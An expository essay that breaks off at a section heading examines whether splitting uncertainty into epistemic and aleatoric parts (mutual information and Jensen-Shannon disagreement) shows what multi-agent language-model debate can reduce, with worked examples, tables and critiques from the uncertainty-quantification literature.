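# Whether the epistemic and aleatoric split shows what debate can reduce in language model answers

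## What is a debate between language models, and what could it reduce?

A debate between language models is a procedure for getting one answer out of several. Each participant, called an agent, first answers a question alone. It then reads what the other agents wrote and answers again, for one or more rounds. The agents may all run the same model (a homogeneous panel) or different models (a heterogeneous panel). The exchange is meant to reveal mistakes, much as two students find errors when they compare homework.

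*Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such debates using a distinction from statistics between uncertainty that more information can remove and uncertainty that it cannot. The paper interprets disagreement between the agents as the removable part. If this interpretation is right, an engineer can tell in advance which questions are worth debating, because disagreement can be measured without knowing the correct answer. To judge the interpretation, we first need to understand how a single model can disagree with itself.

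### Why one model gives many answers

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, about 3.5 English characters for the Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The higher a setting called temperature, the more often the software draws unlikely tokens. The model computes each new set of probabilities from the text so far, including the tokens already drawn, so one early difference can change the rest of a solution. Given the same sum ten times, a model might get it right eight times and wrong twice.

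Setting the temperature to zero often doesn't stop this, even though the software then always takes the most probable token. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He sent a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got back 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next one, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because the server's load varied. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding errors. When the arithmetic was made independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. Users of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 can't set the temperature to zero, because Anthropic returns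 an error for any non-default value.

Queens is part of New York City, so those two continuations differ in wording but hardly in content. Studies of debate therefore usually ignore the wording. They give the agents questions with a definite answer and count only the final answers. An agent's *answer distribution* is the set of probabilities with which it would give each final answer if asked the same question many times. This distribution can't be observed directly, so Qiao and colleagues estimated it from five responses per prompt. That is a small sample. An agent that gives its most common answer 90% of the time will give it in all five responses in 59% of such samples, and so appear certain.

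The usual measure of how spread out a distribution is goes by the name of entropy. If $p(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y).$$

An agent that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0. One that splits evenly between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that splits 90 to 10 has about 0.47 bits. Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the answers and doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If there are two possible answers, an agent that gives the right one nine times in ten has the same entropy as an agent that gives the wrong one nine times in ten.

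### One debate, round by round

Most of this work follows the protocol from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Each agent first solves the problem independently. Each then receives a new prompt containing the other agents' replies, including their reasoning, and gives an updated answer. This step can be repeated as often as the budget allows. Du and colleagues mostly ran three agents for two rounds, all copies of one GPT-3.5 model with the same starting prompt.

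In one of their illustrations, two agents try to work out how many gems are in a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, so the answer is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. The first agent got this straight away. The second treated the number of rubies as unknown, tried out values, and settled on 225. After seeing both solutions, the first agent kept its answer, while the second accepted the 140 rubies but subtracted 35 from the emeralds for no good reason and arrived at 560. After one more exchange, both answered 595.

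A model can also reach the correct answer in such a debate without copying it from another model. Du and colleagues had ChatGPT debate Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, on a problem about downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. A forced restart interrupts the download 40% of the way through and takes 20 minutes, and the download must then start over. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes and Bard 100. The correct answer is 160 minutes, which includes 40 for the interrupted download, 20 for the restart and 100 for the full download. ChatGPT reached it in the second round, after reading Bard's incorrect solution.

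A debate between language models usually ends with a majority vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the procedure with $N$ agents and $T$ rounds. In round $t$, each agent receives the question and its neighbours' replies from round $t-1$, and all agents revise their answers at the same time. After round $T$, a voting function returns the most common answer. An agent's neighbours may be the entire panel or only some of its members, and in a centralised variant one agent gathers the replies and writes the update. With $T = 0$, the agents never see each other's replies, and the procedure is just a majority vote on their initial answers.

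A vote among agents that are each right somewhat more often than not can be more accurate than its members, even if no agent changes its answer. An accurate vote is therefore weak evidence that the debate helped, so Qiao and colleagues scored each agent's final answer instead.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a different design, also called debate, in which two agents compete to convince a human judge, who picks the winner. The relevant uncertainty is therefore the judge's. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) belongs to the same line of work.

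### Two kinds of uncertainty

Qiao and colleagues borrowed a vocabulary with two main terms. *Aleatoric* uncertainty, from the Latin word for dice, comes from chance in the thing being predicted. *Epistemic* uncertainty, from the Greek for knowledge, comes from what the person or machine making the prediction doesn't know. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions: whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds on both, but a dictionary can settle only the second ("kichwa" means head).

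Most real predictions contain both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of a coin that may or may not be fair. You don't know its bias or how the next toss will fall. A thousand practice tosses would remove nearly all your doubt about the bias, but the next toss would be just as random as before.

This is why epistemic uncertainty is called reducible and aleatoric uncertainty irreducible, a shorthand that Hüllermeier and Waegeman also use. The shorthand doesn't specify what reduces the uncertainty. In machine learning, it is commonly training data. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard split as one between a part that more training data would reduce and a part that generally remains however much data there is. A debate of the kind just described supplies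 no training data. The models' parameters stay fixed throughout, and only the text they are given changes. "Reducible" must therefore mean something different for a debate than it does for training a classifier.

Qiao and colleagues apply the split to debate by treating the panel as a set of experts and averaging their answer distributions. The entropy of that average is the sum of two terms, one for how much the agents' distributions differ from one another and one for how spread out each agent's own distribution is. They call the between-agent term epistemic and take it as a proxy for the uncertainty that exchange between agents can reduce. They call the within-agent term aleatoric and take it as a proxy for unstable responses, which a debate may produce. They write that the sum is exact but the interpretation is "operational", and that the consensus a debate produces is "not necessarily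 correct". Without those cautions, the claim to be tested is that disagreement between agents is the reducible part of the uncertainty in their answers, and that debate reduces it.

"Disagreement" here means a difference between answer *distributions*, and two agents with the same distribution can still give different answers. In the treasure chest example, both agents were copies of one model with the same starting prompt, so before they read anything they had the same answer distribution, and 225 and 595 were two draws from it. Their disagreement was therefore zero, and the formula would count the entire spread as aleatoric. Yet the exchange still corrected the mistake. One example is not proof, but it suggests that the labels need checking before anyone relies on them.

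### Three things called reduction

People who say that a debate "reduces uncertainty" may have any of the following in mind:

- The agents agree more: their answer distributions move closer together.
- The answers are less spread out: the entropy of an agent's distribution, or of the panel's average, goes down.
- The answers are more often right.

A researcher can compute agreement and spread from the answers alone, but needs an answer key to count the correct answers. These three measures need not change together, as a small example shows.

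Suppose two agents debate a question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong. Before the debate, agent A gives the right answer with probability 0.9 and agent B with probability 0.1. Afterwards, their distributions are identical. Both give the right answer with probability 0.9 if A persuaded B, or 0.1 if B persuaded A.

| | Before the debate | Both end at 0.9 | Both end at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
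| Disagreement between the agents (bits) | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Average spread within an agent (bits) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Entropy of the panel's average distribution (bits) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Average probability of the right answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In both cases, disagreement falls to zero and the panel's total entropy falls by 0.53 bits. But the average chance of a right answer rises by 40 percentage points in one case and falls by 40 in the other. The uncertainty figures are therefore the same whether the debate changes wrong answers to the right one (*corrections*) or the right answer to wrong ones (*corruptions*).

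Other outcomes show how the remaining meanings differ. If A and B meet halfway, at 0.5 each, they agree perfectly, but the panel's average distribution is as spread out as it was at the start, and each agent's own distribution is more spread out. Accuracy can also improve while the agents disagree more. If A rises from 0.9 to 1 and B from 0.1 to 0.2, the average chance of a right answer rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and disagreement rises from 0.53 to 0.61 bits.

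Bayes' rule, the standard recipe for updating beliefs on evidence, is consistent with both the good ending and the bad one. Qiao and colleagues use it to describe each revision. The odds that an agent is right after reading its peers' messages equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by a factor. That factor is the probability of the messages if the agent is right, divided by their probability if it is wrong. Agent B needs a factor of 81 to go from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 9 to 1, and a factor of 1/81 takes agent A from 9 to 1 down to 1 to 9. The rule doesn't determine how large the factor will be. For debate to help on average, sound arguments have to move agents more than unsound ones do, and only experiments can establish whether this is true of particular models.

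Measured spread has not always tracked accuracy in debate experiments. When Qiao and colleagues had two copies of a small Qwen model debate mathematics problems, accuracy rose over the rounds, but so did token entropy, the uncertainty about the next token in the agents' replies. Token entropy is a cruder measure than the entropy of final answers because it also registers uncertainty about phrasing, but anyone who relied on it would have concluded that the debate was making matters worse. Du and colleagues found the opposite problem in the original experiments. Their debates typically converged on a single answer that was sometimes wrong, and the agents would then confidently affirm it as correct and consistent with what all the others had said.

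## How is predictive uncertainty split into two parts?

Qiao and colleagues took their formula from Bayesian deep learning, where it describes a single neural network whose parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are uncertain. Many settings of these parameters may fit the training data about equally well but give different predictions for a new input. Bayesian methods keep all of these settings and assign each a probability given the data. This distribution is called the *posterior*.

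A prediction is uncertain because the posterior covers many settings and because each setting may give only probabilities. The formula separates these two contributions, and it has one version for variance and another for entropy.

### The variance version

Let $Y$ be the quantity to predict and $\theta$ the unknown parameters. If we knew $\theta$, the prediction would have a mean $E[Y\mid\theta]$ and a variance $\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid\theta)$. A variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, so

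$$E[Y^2\mid\theta] = \mathrm{Var}(Y\mid\theta) + \big(E[Y\mid\theta]\big)^2.$$

Now average both sides over the posterior and subtract $(E[Y])^2$. The left side becomes $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. On the right, the average of $(E[Y\mid\theta])^2$ minus $(E[Y])^2$ is the variance of $E[Y\mid\theta]$ as $\theta$ varies. This gives the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{E_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(E[Y\mid\theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

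For a yes-or-no outcome, let $Y$ be 1 or 0 and let $\theta$ be the probability of a 1, with average $\bar\theta$. The law then reads

$$\bar\theta(1-\bar\theta) = E[\theta(1-\theta)] + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely for the earlier coin, the variance of the next toss is 1/4, of which 1/6 is aleatoric and 1/12 epistemic. After a thousand tosses, about half of them heads, the epistemic part has nearly vanished, but the total is still 1/4 because the aleatoric part has risen to almost 1/4. The aleatoric part can change while the coin stays the same because it is an estimate of the coin's randomness based on what the observer knows.

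Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, applied the variance version to tasks such as judging how far away each pixel of an image is. Their network outputs a predicted value $\hat y$ and also a variance $\hat\sigma^2$ for the noise it expects at that pixel. To vary the parameters they used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. Engineers usually do this only during training, but Kendall and Gal left it on afterwards, so that each of $T$ passes over the same image used a slightly different network. The spread of the $T$ predicted values estimates the epistemic part, and the average of the $T$ predicted variances estimates the aleatoric part:

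$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t \hat y_t^2 - \Big(\frac1T\sum_t \hat y_t\Big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t \hat\sigma_t^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

They also trained a network to label the objects in street scenes. Aleatoric uncertainty was high along the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera. Epistemic uncertainty was high on pixels that were hard to interpret, including a footpath that the network failed to mark.

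### The entropy version

The variance version works only for numerical answers, so it can't be used on the options of a multiple-choice question. Even with numerical answers, it can miss disagreement. Suppose one agent answers 10 or 30 with equal probability, while another answers 20 with probability 3/4 and 0 or 40 with probability 1/8 each. Both have a mean of 20 and a variance of 100, so the measured disagreement is zero, although the two agents never give the same answer. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, recommend the entropy version for cases like this because it depends on the whole distribution.

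Write $p(y\mid\theta)$ for the probability of answer $y$ under parameters $\theta$, and $\bar p(y)$ for its average over the posterior. A standard measure of how far one setting's distribution lies from the average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D_\theta = \sum_y p(y\mid\theta)\log_2\frac{p(y\mid\theta)}{\bar p(y)}.$$

Split the logarithm of the fraction into a difference and average over $\theta$. The part with $\log_2 p(y\mid\theta)$ becomes minus the average entropy of the individual settings. In the part with $\log_2\bar p(y)$, averaging turns $p(y\mid\theta)$ into $\bar p(y)$, which leaves the entropy of the average. So $E_\theta[D_\theta] = H(\bar p) - E_\theta[H(p(\cdot\mid\theta))]$, or

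$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{E_\theta\big[H(p(\cdot\mid\theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The epistemic term $I(Y;\theta)$ is the *mutual information* between the answer and the parameters. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every parameter setting gives the same distribution over answers. It is also symmetric, so learning $\theta$ would reduce our uncertainty about $Y$ by as much, on average, as learning $Y$ would reduce our uncertainty about $\theta$.

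*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) uses this symmetry in active learning, where a program chooses which unlabelled examples a human should label next. The aim is to find the example whose label would give the most information about the parameters. Computing this directly means measuring entropy in a space with perhaps thousands of dimensions, and updating the posterior separately for every candidate example and every possible label. Because of the symmetry, the same quantity can be computed from the predictions alone, as total entropy minus average entropy. It is large where the averaged prediction is uncertain but each parameter setting gives a confident prediction, which means that the settings' predictions conflict. The method is called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD.

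The idea that disagreement shows what a model can still learn comes from this setting, where a human then supplies the correct label. Nobody supplies the label in a debate, so the disagreement term may not measure reducible uncertainty there. The next section covers this question.

In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) set out the variance and entropy versions of the split and tested whether it improves active learning. In one problem they fitted a noisy curve with plenty of data at the edges and in the middle but little in between. The epistemic term was highest where data were scarce, while total uncertainty failed to pick out those regions. They then let the program choose new data for 150 rounds, guided either by the epistemic term or by total entropy. Choosing by the epistemic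 term gave better predictions on this curve (an average log-likelihood of −1.79 against −1.92, where higher is better) and much better ones on a simulated river (1.18 against 0.57). It made almost no difference on a third problem, where the epistemic term and total uncertainty behaved alike. So the split can separate uncertainty that more data would reduce from uncertainty that it would not, when the noise is in the data and each new observation comes from the process the model is trying to learn.

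### From a posterior to a few models

Nobody can average over every possible setting of a large network, so researchers use a sample. They either run one network many times with dropout or train several networks from different random starting points, which together form an *ensemble*. Training is expensive, and ensembles usually have only five to ten members, according to Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. With $N$ members whose distributions are $p_1,\dots,p_N$ and whose average is $\bar p$, the entropy version becomes

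$$H(\bar p) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N H(p_i) + \mathrm{JS}(p_1,\dots,p_N).$$

The last term, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the members from $\bar p$. In a debate, it measures disagreement between agents, while the average entropy measures the spread within each agent's own distribution, averaged over agents.

This equation holds for any set of distributions, because the derivation used only the fact that $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$. The members don't have to be samples from a posterior, share a design or include a good model. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) notes that the quantities depend on the predictions and not on how anyone generated them. The equation would also hold for five weather forecasters or five loaded dice. So the fact that the parts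 add up doesn't show whether "epistemic" and "aleatoric" are the right names for them.

For a panel, the disagreement term measures how much your uncertainty about a randomly chosen agent's answer to the question would fall if you learned which agent was chosen.

The size of each part also depends on what we count as a member. An agent that gives each of two answers half the time has 1 bit of entropy. If we count the agent as one member, all of that entropy is aleatoric. But a language model's software uses a random seed to draw tokens, and if the seed is fixed and rounding errors are controlled, the agent always gives the same answer. If we count each seed as a separate member, each member has zero entropy, and the same 1 bit is all epistemic. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the split a modelling convention and warn that the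 same variability can fall under either label, depending on the choice of model and inputs.

### Three panels of two agents

The table gives both versions for a simple case, in which two agents answer a question with one right and one wrong answer. It covers three panels, each described by its agents' probabilities of answering correctly. For the variance version, $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

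| | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the right answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Variance within agents | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Variance between agents | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Total entropy (bits) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Entropy within agents (bits) | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Disagreement between agents (bits) | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |

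The panel from the previous section, at 0.9 and 0.1, has an average of 0.5, so its total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each agent alone has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and each lies 0.4 from the average, which adds 0.4² = 0.16.

Total uncertainty is the same for this panel and the panel at 0.5 and 0.5, whichever version we use. Only the split shows that the agents in this panel hold opposite views, while neither agent in the other panel favours an answer. This distinction is the best argument for applying the formula to debates, because two agents with opposite views have something to discuss.

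When both agents give the correct answer a probability of 0.1, they share a confident error. If they answer independently, both will be wrong 81% of the time. Their disagreement is zero, and their total uncertainty is the lowest in the table, the same as if each were right 90% of the time. An engineer who used disagreement to choose which questions to debate would skip this one, although it has the most room for improvement.

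Ensembles of image classifiers make errors of this kind too. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, describe cases in which all the members are confident and wrong, so entropy stays low. They write that disagreement reflects the hypotheses the ensemble already contains and can't reveal ignorance about missing ones. They trained five networks to sort photographs into ten classes and then mixed in pictures of house numbers, which belonged to none of the classes, so any label the networks gave them was wrong. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but their epistemic term wasn't systematically higher than that of the familiar photographs.

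### Is mutual information a measure of ignorance?

Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics but doubt that mutual information measures lack of knowledge. They check it against properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty ought to have, one of which is that it should be highest when the learner knows nothing. Statisticians often represent complete ignorance about a coin by treating every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The total entropy of the next toss is then 1 bit, which the formula splits into 0.72 aleatoric and 0.28 epistemic. The epistemic term reaches its maximum of 1 bit for someone who is sure that the coin always lands the same way but doesn't know which, even though that person knows a great deal about the coin. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

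This matters for debate because the formula gives the panel at 0.5 and 0.5 the same 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty whether its agents understand the question perfectly and know that the outcome is a matter of chance, or are just guessing. The objection applies mainly to calling the disagreement term "epistemic" and treating the rest as uncertainty that knowledge couldn't remove. It is a weaker objection to using disagreement to choose questions for debate, since conflict may be just what an engineer wants to find.

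Another objection is that mutual information changes when the agents' probabilities shift, even if the gap between them stays the same. If two agents give an answer probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the mutual information is 0.03 bits. If they give it 0 and 0.2, the mutual information is 0.11 bits, nearly four times as much. The same gap therefore produces more mutual information when the probabilities are near 0 or 1 than when they are near 0.5.

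When a belief spreads out around an unchanged mean, mutual information must rise. The total entropy stays the same, but the average entropy within the belief falls because the entropy curve bends downwards, and mutual information is the difference between the two. Wimmer and colleagues therefore seem to be mistaken when they also object that mutual information can fail to rise in this case. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) repeat the objection in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*. The example Wimmer and colleagues give moves the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, so it doesn't test the property.

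They also question whether the two parts should add up to the total at all. If ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty had the same maximum, a learner who has seen no data should be at the maximum on both. The aleatoric part is the difference between them, so it would have to be zero even if the process is noisy. Mutual information avoids this contradiction only because it isn't at its maximum for such a learner. The formula's aleatoric term is the learner's current guess about the noise, as with the coin above, so it also reflects the learner's ignorance.

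Their experiments fit this diagnosis. They trained image classifiers on increasing amounts of data, which should leave the noise in the images unchanged. In three of four cases the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as data was added, so it had included uncertainty that more data removed. In another test they shrank the training images to as little as 3 × 3 pixels. Accuracy fell sharply, but with one exception the epistemic estimate stayed low and almost constant.

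### The variance version for separate answers

*Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposed a variance-based measure to meet these criticisms, and Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, developed it for separate answers. Their method treats each possible answer $k$ as its own yes-or-no question, applies the law of total variance to its probability $\theta_k$, and adds up the results:

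$$\sum_k \mathrm{Var}(Y_k) = \sum_k E[\theta_k(1-\theta_k)] + \sum_k \mathrm{Var}(\theta_k).$$

When there are only two possible answers, this doubles the variances in the table of panels. Because each answer has its own term, the method also works for answers that aren't numbers, and it detects the disagreement between the agents whose answers both averaged 20.

Sale and colleagues explain both versions in terms of a forecaster who receives a penalty for inaccurate predictions. Total uncertainty is the lowest average penalty the forecaster can achieve without knowing $\theta$. Aleatoric uncertainty is the lowest average penalty when the forecaster knows $\theta$, and epistemic uncertainty is the reduction in penalty from knowing it. A logarithmic penalty leads to entropy and mutual information, and a squared-error penalty leads to variance. The two parts add up to the total because epistemic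 uncertainty is defined as the difference between the two penalties.

The variance version removes the objection about shifted beliefs, because agents at 0.4 and 0.6 have the same between-agent variance per answer, 0.01, as agents at 0 and 0.2. The objection about ignorance remains. When every bias of a coin is equally likely, the epistemic variance is 1/12, which is lower than the 1/4 for someone who knows that the coin always lands the same way but not which way. Sale and colleagues acknowledge this in their theorem, where they describe only total uncertainty as highest under ignorance.

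The choice between variance and entropy seems to matter little in practice. When Sale and colleagues used the epistemic term to detect images unlike the training data, the variance and entropy versions scored 0.882 and 0.895 on one pair of datasets and 0.761 and 0.760 on another, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Grünefeld and colleagues applied the variance version to single language models, estimating how much an answer's probability would change if the model's parameters were slightly different. They checked whether the uncertainty was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The combined aleatoric and epistemic estimates scored 0.63 on the same scale for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and close to chance for the factual questions of TriviaQA.

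### What small panels can and can't show

Debates usually have between two and seven agents. Christensen and colleagues proved that the number of agents limits the values the two parts can take. With $N$ agents and $C$ possible answers, the disagreement can't exceed $\log_2\min(C,N)$ bits. This is because disagreement is the information an answer carries about which agent gave it, which can't exceed the $\log_2 N$ bits needed to identify one of $N$ agents or the $\log_2 C$ bits that a choice among $C$ answers can hold.

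Two agents can have at most 1 bit of disagreement, which they reach when each is certain of a different answer. Seven agents who are each certain of a different answer have 2.81 bits. On a yes-or-no question the limit is 1 bit for a panel of any size, and panels with an odd number of agents can't quite reach it because they can't split evenly. A disagreement of 0.9 bits is therefore nearly the maximum for a pair but less than a third of the maximum for seven agents on an open-ended question. A rule such as "debate whenever disagreement exceeds half a bit" would set the threshold at a different share of the maximum for different panels.

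The parts also restrict each other when the agents are confident. Suppose three agents are each completely certain, so the within-agent spread is zero. Their votes can only divide 3–0, 2–1 or 1–1–1, with disagreements of 0, 0.92 and 1.58 bits. The disagreement can fall between these values only if at least one agent is uncertain. For example, let two agents be certain of one answer while the third gives another answer with probability $s$. As $s$ rises from 0 to 1, the disagreement rises from 0 to 0.92 bits. The average within-agent spread is the third agent's entropy divided by three, so it rises from zero to 1/3 of a bit at $s=0.5$, then falls back to zero.

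With $N$ agents, the same construction requires an average spread of at most $\log(2)/N$, or $1/N$ bits. Christensen and colleagues proved that, for two possible answers, this construction gives the exact boundary between possible and impossible combinations of the two terms. They conjecture the same for more answers, and their simulations support this. When the aleatoric term is below $1/N$ bits, some values of the epistemic term are impossible, so the two terms can't vary independently.

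The agents at 0.9 and 0.1 are in this range, since their average spread of 0.47 bits is just under 1/2. For a pair with that average spread, disagreement is at most about 0.2 bits if both agents favour the same answer and at least about 0.44 bits if they favour different ones. The disagreement term for such a pair therefore shows little more than whether the agents favour the same answer.

If a question has two possible answers and the panel's average probability for one of them is high enough, the within-agent part must also be larger than the between-agent part, whatever probabilities the individual agents give. The last column of the table gives the average probability at which this happens, which follows from the boundary that Christensen and colleagues derived.

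| Agents | Most disagreement possible, open-ended question (bits) | Most disagreement possible, two answers (bits) | The parts are coupled below this average spread (bits) | The within-agent part must be larger above this average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 83% |
| 5 | 2.32 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 93% |
| 7 | 2.81 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 96% |

If one agent is certain of an answer and another gives it half the time, their average is 75%, and the uncertainty splits into 0.50 bits within agents (aleatoric) and 0.31 bits between them (epistemic). With an average this high, the between-agent part can't be the larger one for any pair, so the split is weak grounds for concluding that debate has little to offer. With seven agents, this restriction applies only when the panel is almost unanimous, so larger panels allow a more informative split.

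Small panels also tend to underestimate disagreement in the population they come from. In a large pool of models, half at 0.9 and half at 0.1, the disagreement is 0.53 bits. Two models picked at random will be of the same kind half the time and have no disagreement, so the average over many pairs is only 0.27 bits. Christensen and colleagues reduce this bias with the jackknife, a method that recomputes the estimate with each member left out in turn and extrapolates from the change. The correction is appropriate when the panel represents a wider population. It isn't needed if the question is only how much these particular agents disagree, though sampling few answers per agent still causes a separate error.

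Gillis and Trappenberg describe a measure without these limits, the expected pairwise Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares every member with every other member instead of with the average. It becomes infinite as soon as one member gives zero probability to an answer that another sometimes gives. This is a drawback for debates, because it will happen very often if an engineer estimates each agent's distribution from five responses. Gillis and Trappenberg also discuss a pairwise version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which stays finite but is less sensitive.

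The restrictions on confident panels may become more important as models improve. Christensen and colleagues trained ensembles of image classifiers with 4 million to 41 million parameters per network. The larger networks were more accurate and more confident, and the epistemic share of their total uncertainty fell to about 20%. Yet the aleatoric term was often better than the epistemic term at detecting images from classes the networks had never seen. Christensen and colleagues attribute the falling share partly to the boundary and partly to other causes. If language models behave the same way, a panel of stronger models will show a smaller epistemic share partly because its members are more confident, even if they could learn as much from one another as before.

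## Is epistemic uncertainty the part that can be reduced?

To call an uncertainty reducible is to predict that it would fall if someone gathered more information. But the formula for the epistemic term uses only a learner's current predictions. Calling this term "reducible" is accurate only if it falls when the information arrives and the aleatoric term stays the same.

Kendall and Gal define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the model that "can be explained away given enough data". To test this, they trained their depth-estimating network on a quarter, half and all of a set of laser-scanned scenes. On test images from the same set, the average epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed close to 0.5.

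More training data did not always reduce epistemic variance on unfamiliar images. Kendall and Gal also tested their street-scene network on indoor scenes. With four times as many street scenes in training, its epistemic variance (in thousandths) fell from 1.96 to 1.36 on streets but rose from 10.9 to 11.8 indoors. In the depth experiment, more data lowered the epistemic variance on unfamiliar scenes from 15.0 to 4.87. Kendall and Gal noted that training data might not explain away the uncertainty for images unlike those in the training set, but they kept the definition.

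### Reducible by what?

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on engineering risk, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) had already made the labels depend on the modeller. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller doesn't.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman ask what "reducible" means and conclude that neither aleatoric nor epistemic uncertainty is an absolute notion. Suppose a program has to tell two species of bird apart by weight, and their weights overlap. Weighing more birds won't help in the overlap, so the uncertainty there is aleatoric. If someone also measures wing length, the species may separate completely, which would remove the aleatoric uncertainty. But the program would then have to learn a boundary in two dimensions instead of one, which takes more data, so its epistemic uncertainty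 would go up. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) likewise describes the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty as the analyst's choice.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the definition and the formula do not agree even after the analyst has fixed the setting.

### A coin that the usual data can't explain

Young's example has two regions. In region 0, every label is a fair coin flip. In region 1, a hidden coin $J$, flipped once at the start, determines whether the labels are all 0 or all 1. The training data come only from region 0, and the task is to predict a label in region 1.

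The learner can only give even odds, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Anyone who knew $J$ could predict the label with certainty, so the aleatoric term is zero and the entire bit is epistemic. A single label from region 1 would reduce the epistemic term to zero, but labels from region 0 are fair coin flips whatever $J$ is, so no number of them would reduce it.

Researchers commonly assume that epistemic uncertainty equals the mutual-information term and that it is the part more training data would remove. These assumptions conflict here, because the mutual-information term is the whole bit and more training data would remove none of it. If the bit isn't epistemic, it has to be aleatoric, yet the aleatoric term is zero.

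A defender of the definition could reply that "reducible" means reducible by some data or other, and that a label from region 1 is data. Young accepts this but points out that the defender must then specify which data count. Young also argues that researchers rely on the narrow meaning in practice, even if few would defend it when asked. They rely on it when they validate an estimate of epistemic uncertainty by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows, as Kendall and Gal did.

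The example is less of a problem for active learning. BALD, which picks the examples whose labels should reveal most about the parameters, would score every example in region 0 at zero and every example in region 1 at 1 bit. If a human can label an example from region 1, BALD will select it. It fails only if all available examples lie in region 0.

The problem remains even when the training data include a few examples from region 1. Young proved that the epistemic term then shrinks towards zero, but that the number of examples needed grows in inverse proportion to region 1's share of the data. If that share is one in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that a thousand extra examples will include none from region 1.

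In a noisy version, each label in region 1 matches $J$ only 90% of the time. Someone who knew $J$ would then give a label of 1 a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1. The panel of two agents had the same two probabilities, so the split is again 0.53 bits epistemic and 0.47 aleatoric. Labels from region 0 do not reduce the epistemic part. One label from region 1 lowers it to 0.21 bits on average, and two lower it to 0.12.

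### Acquisition classes

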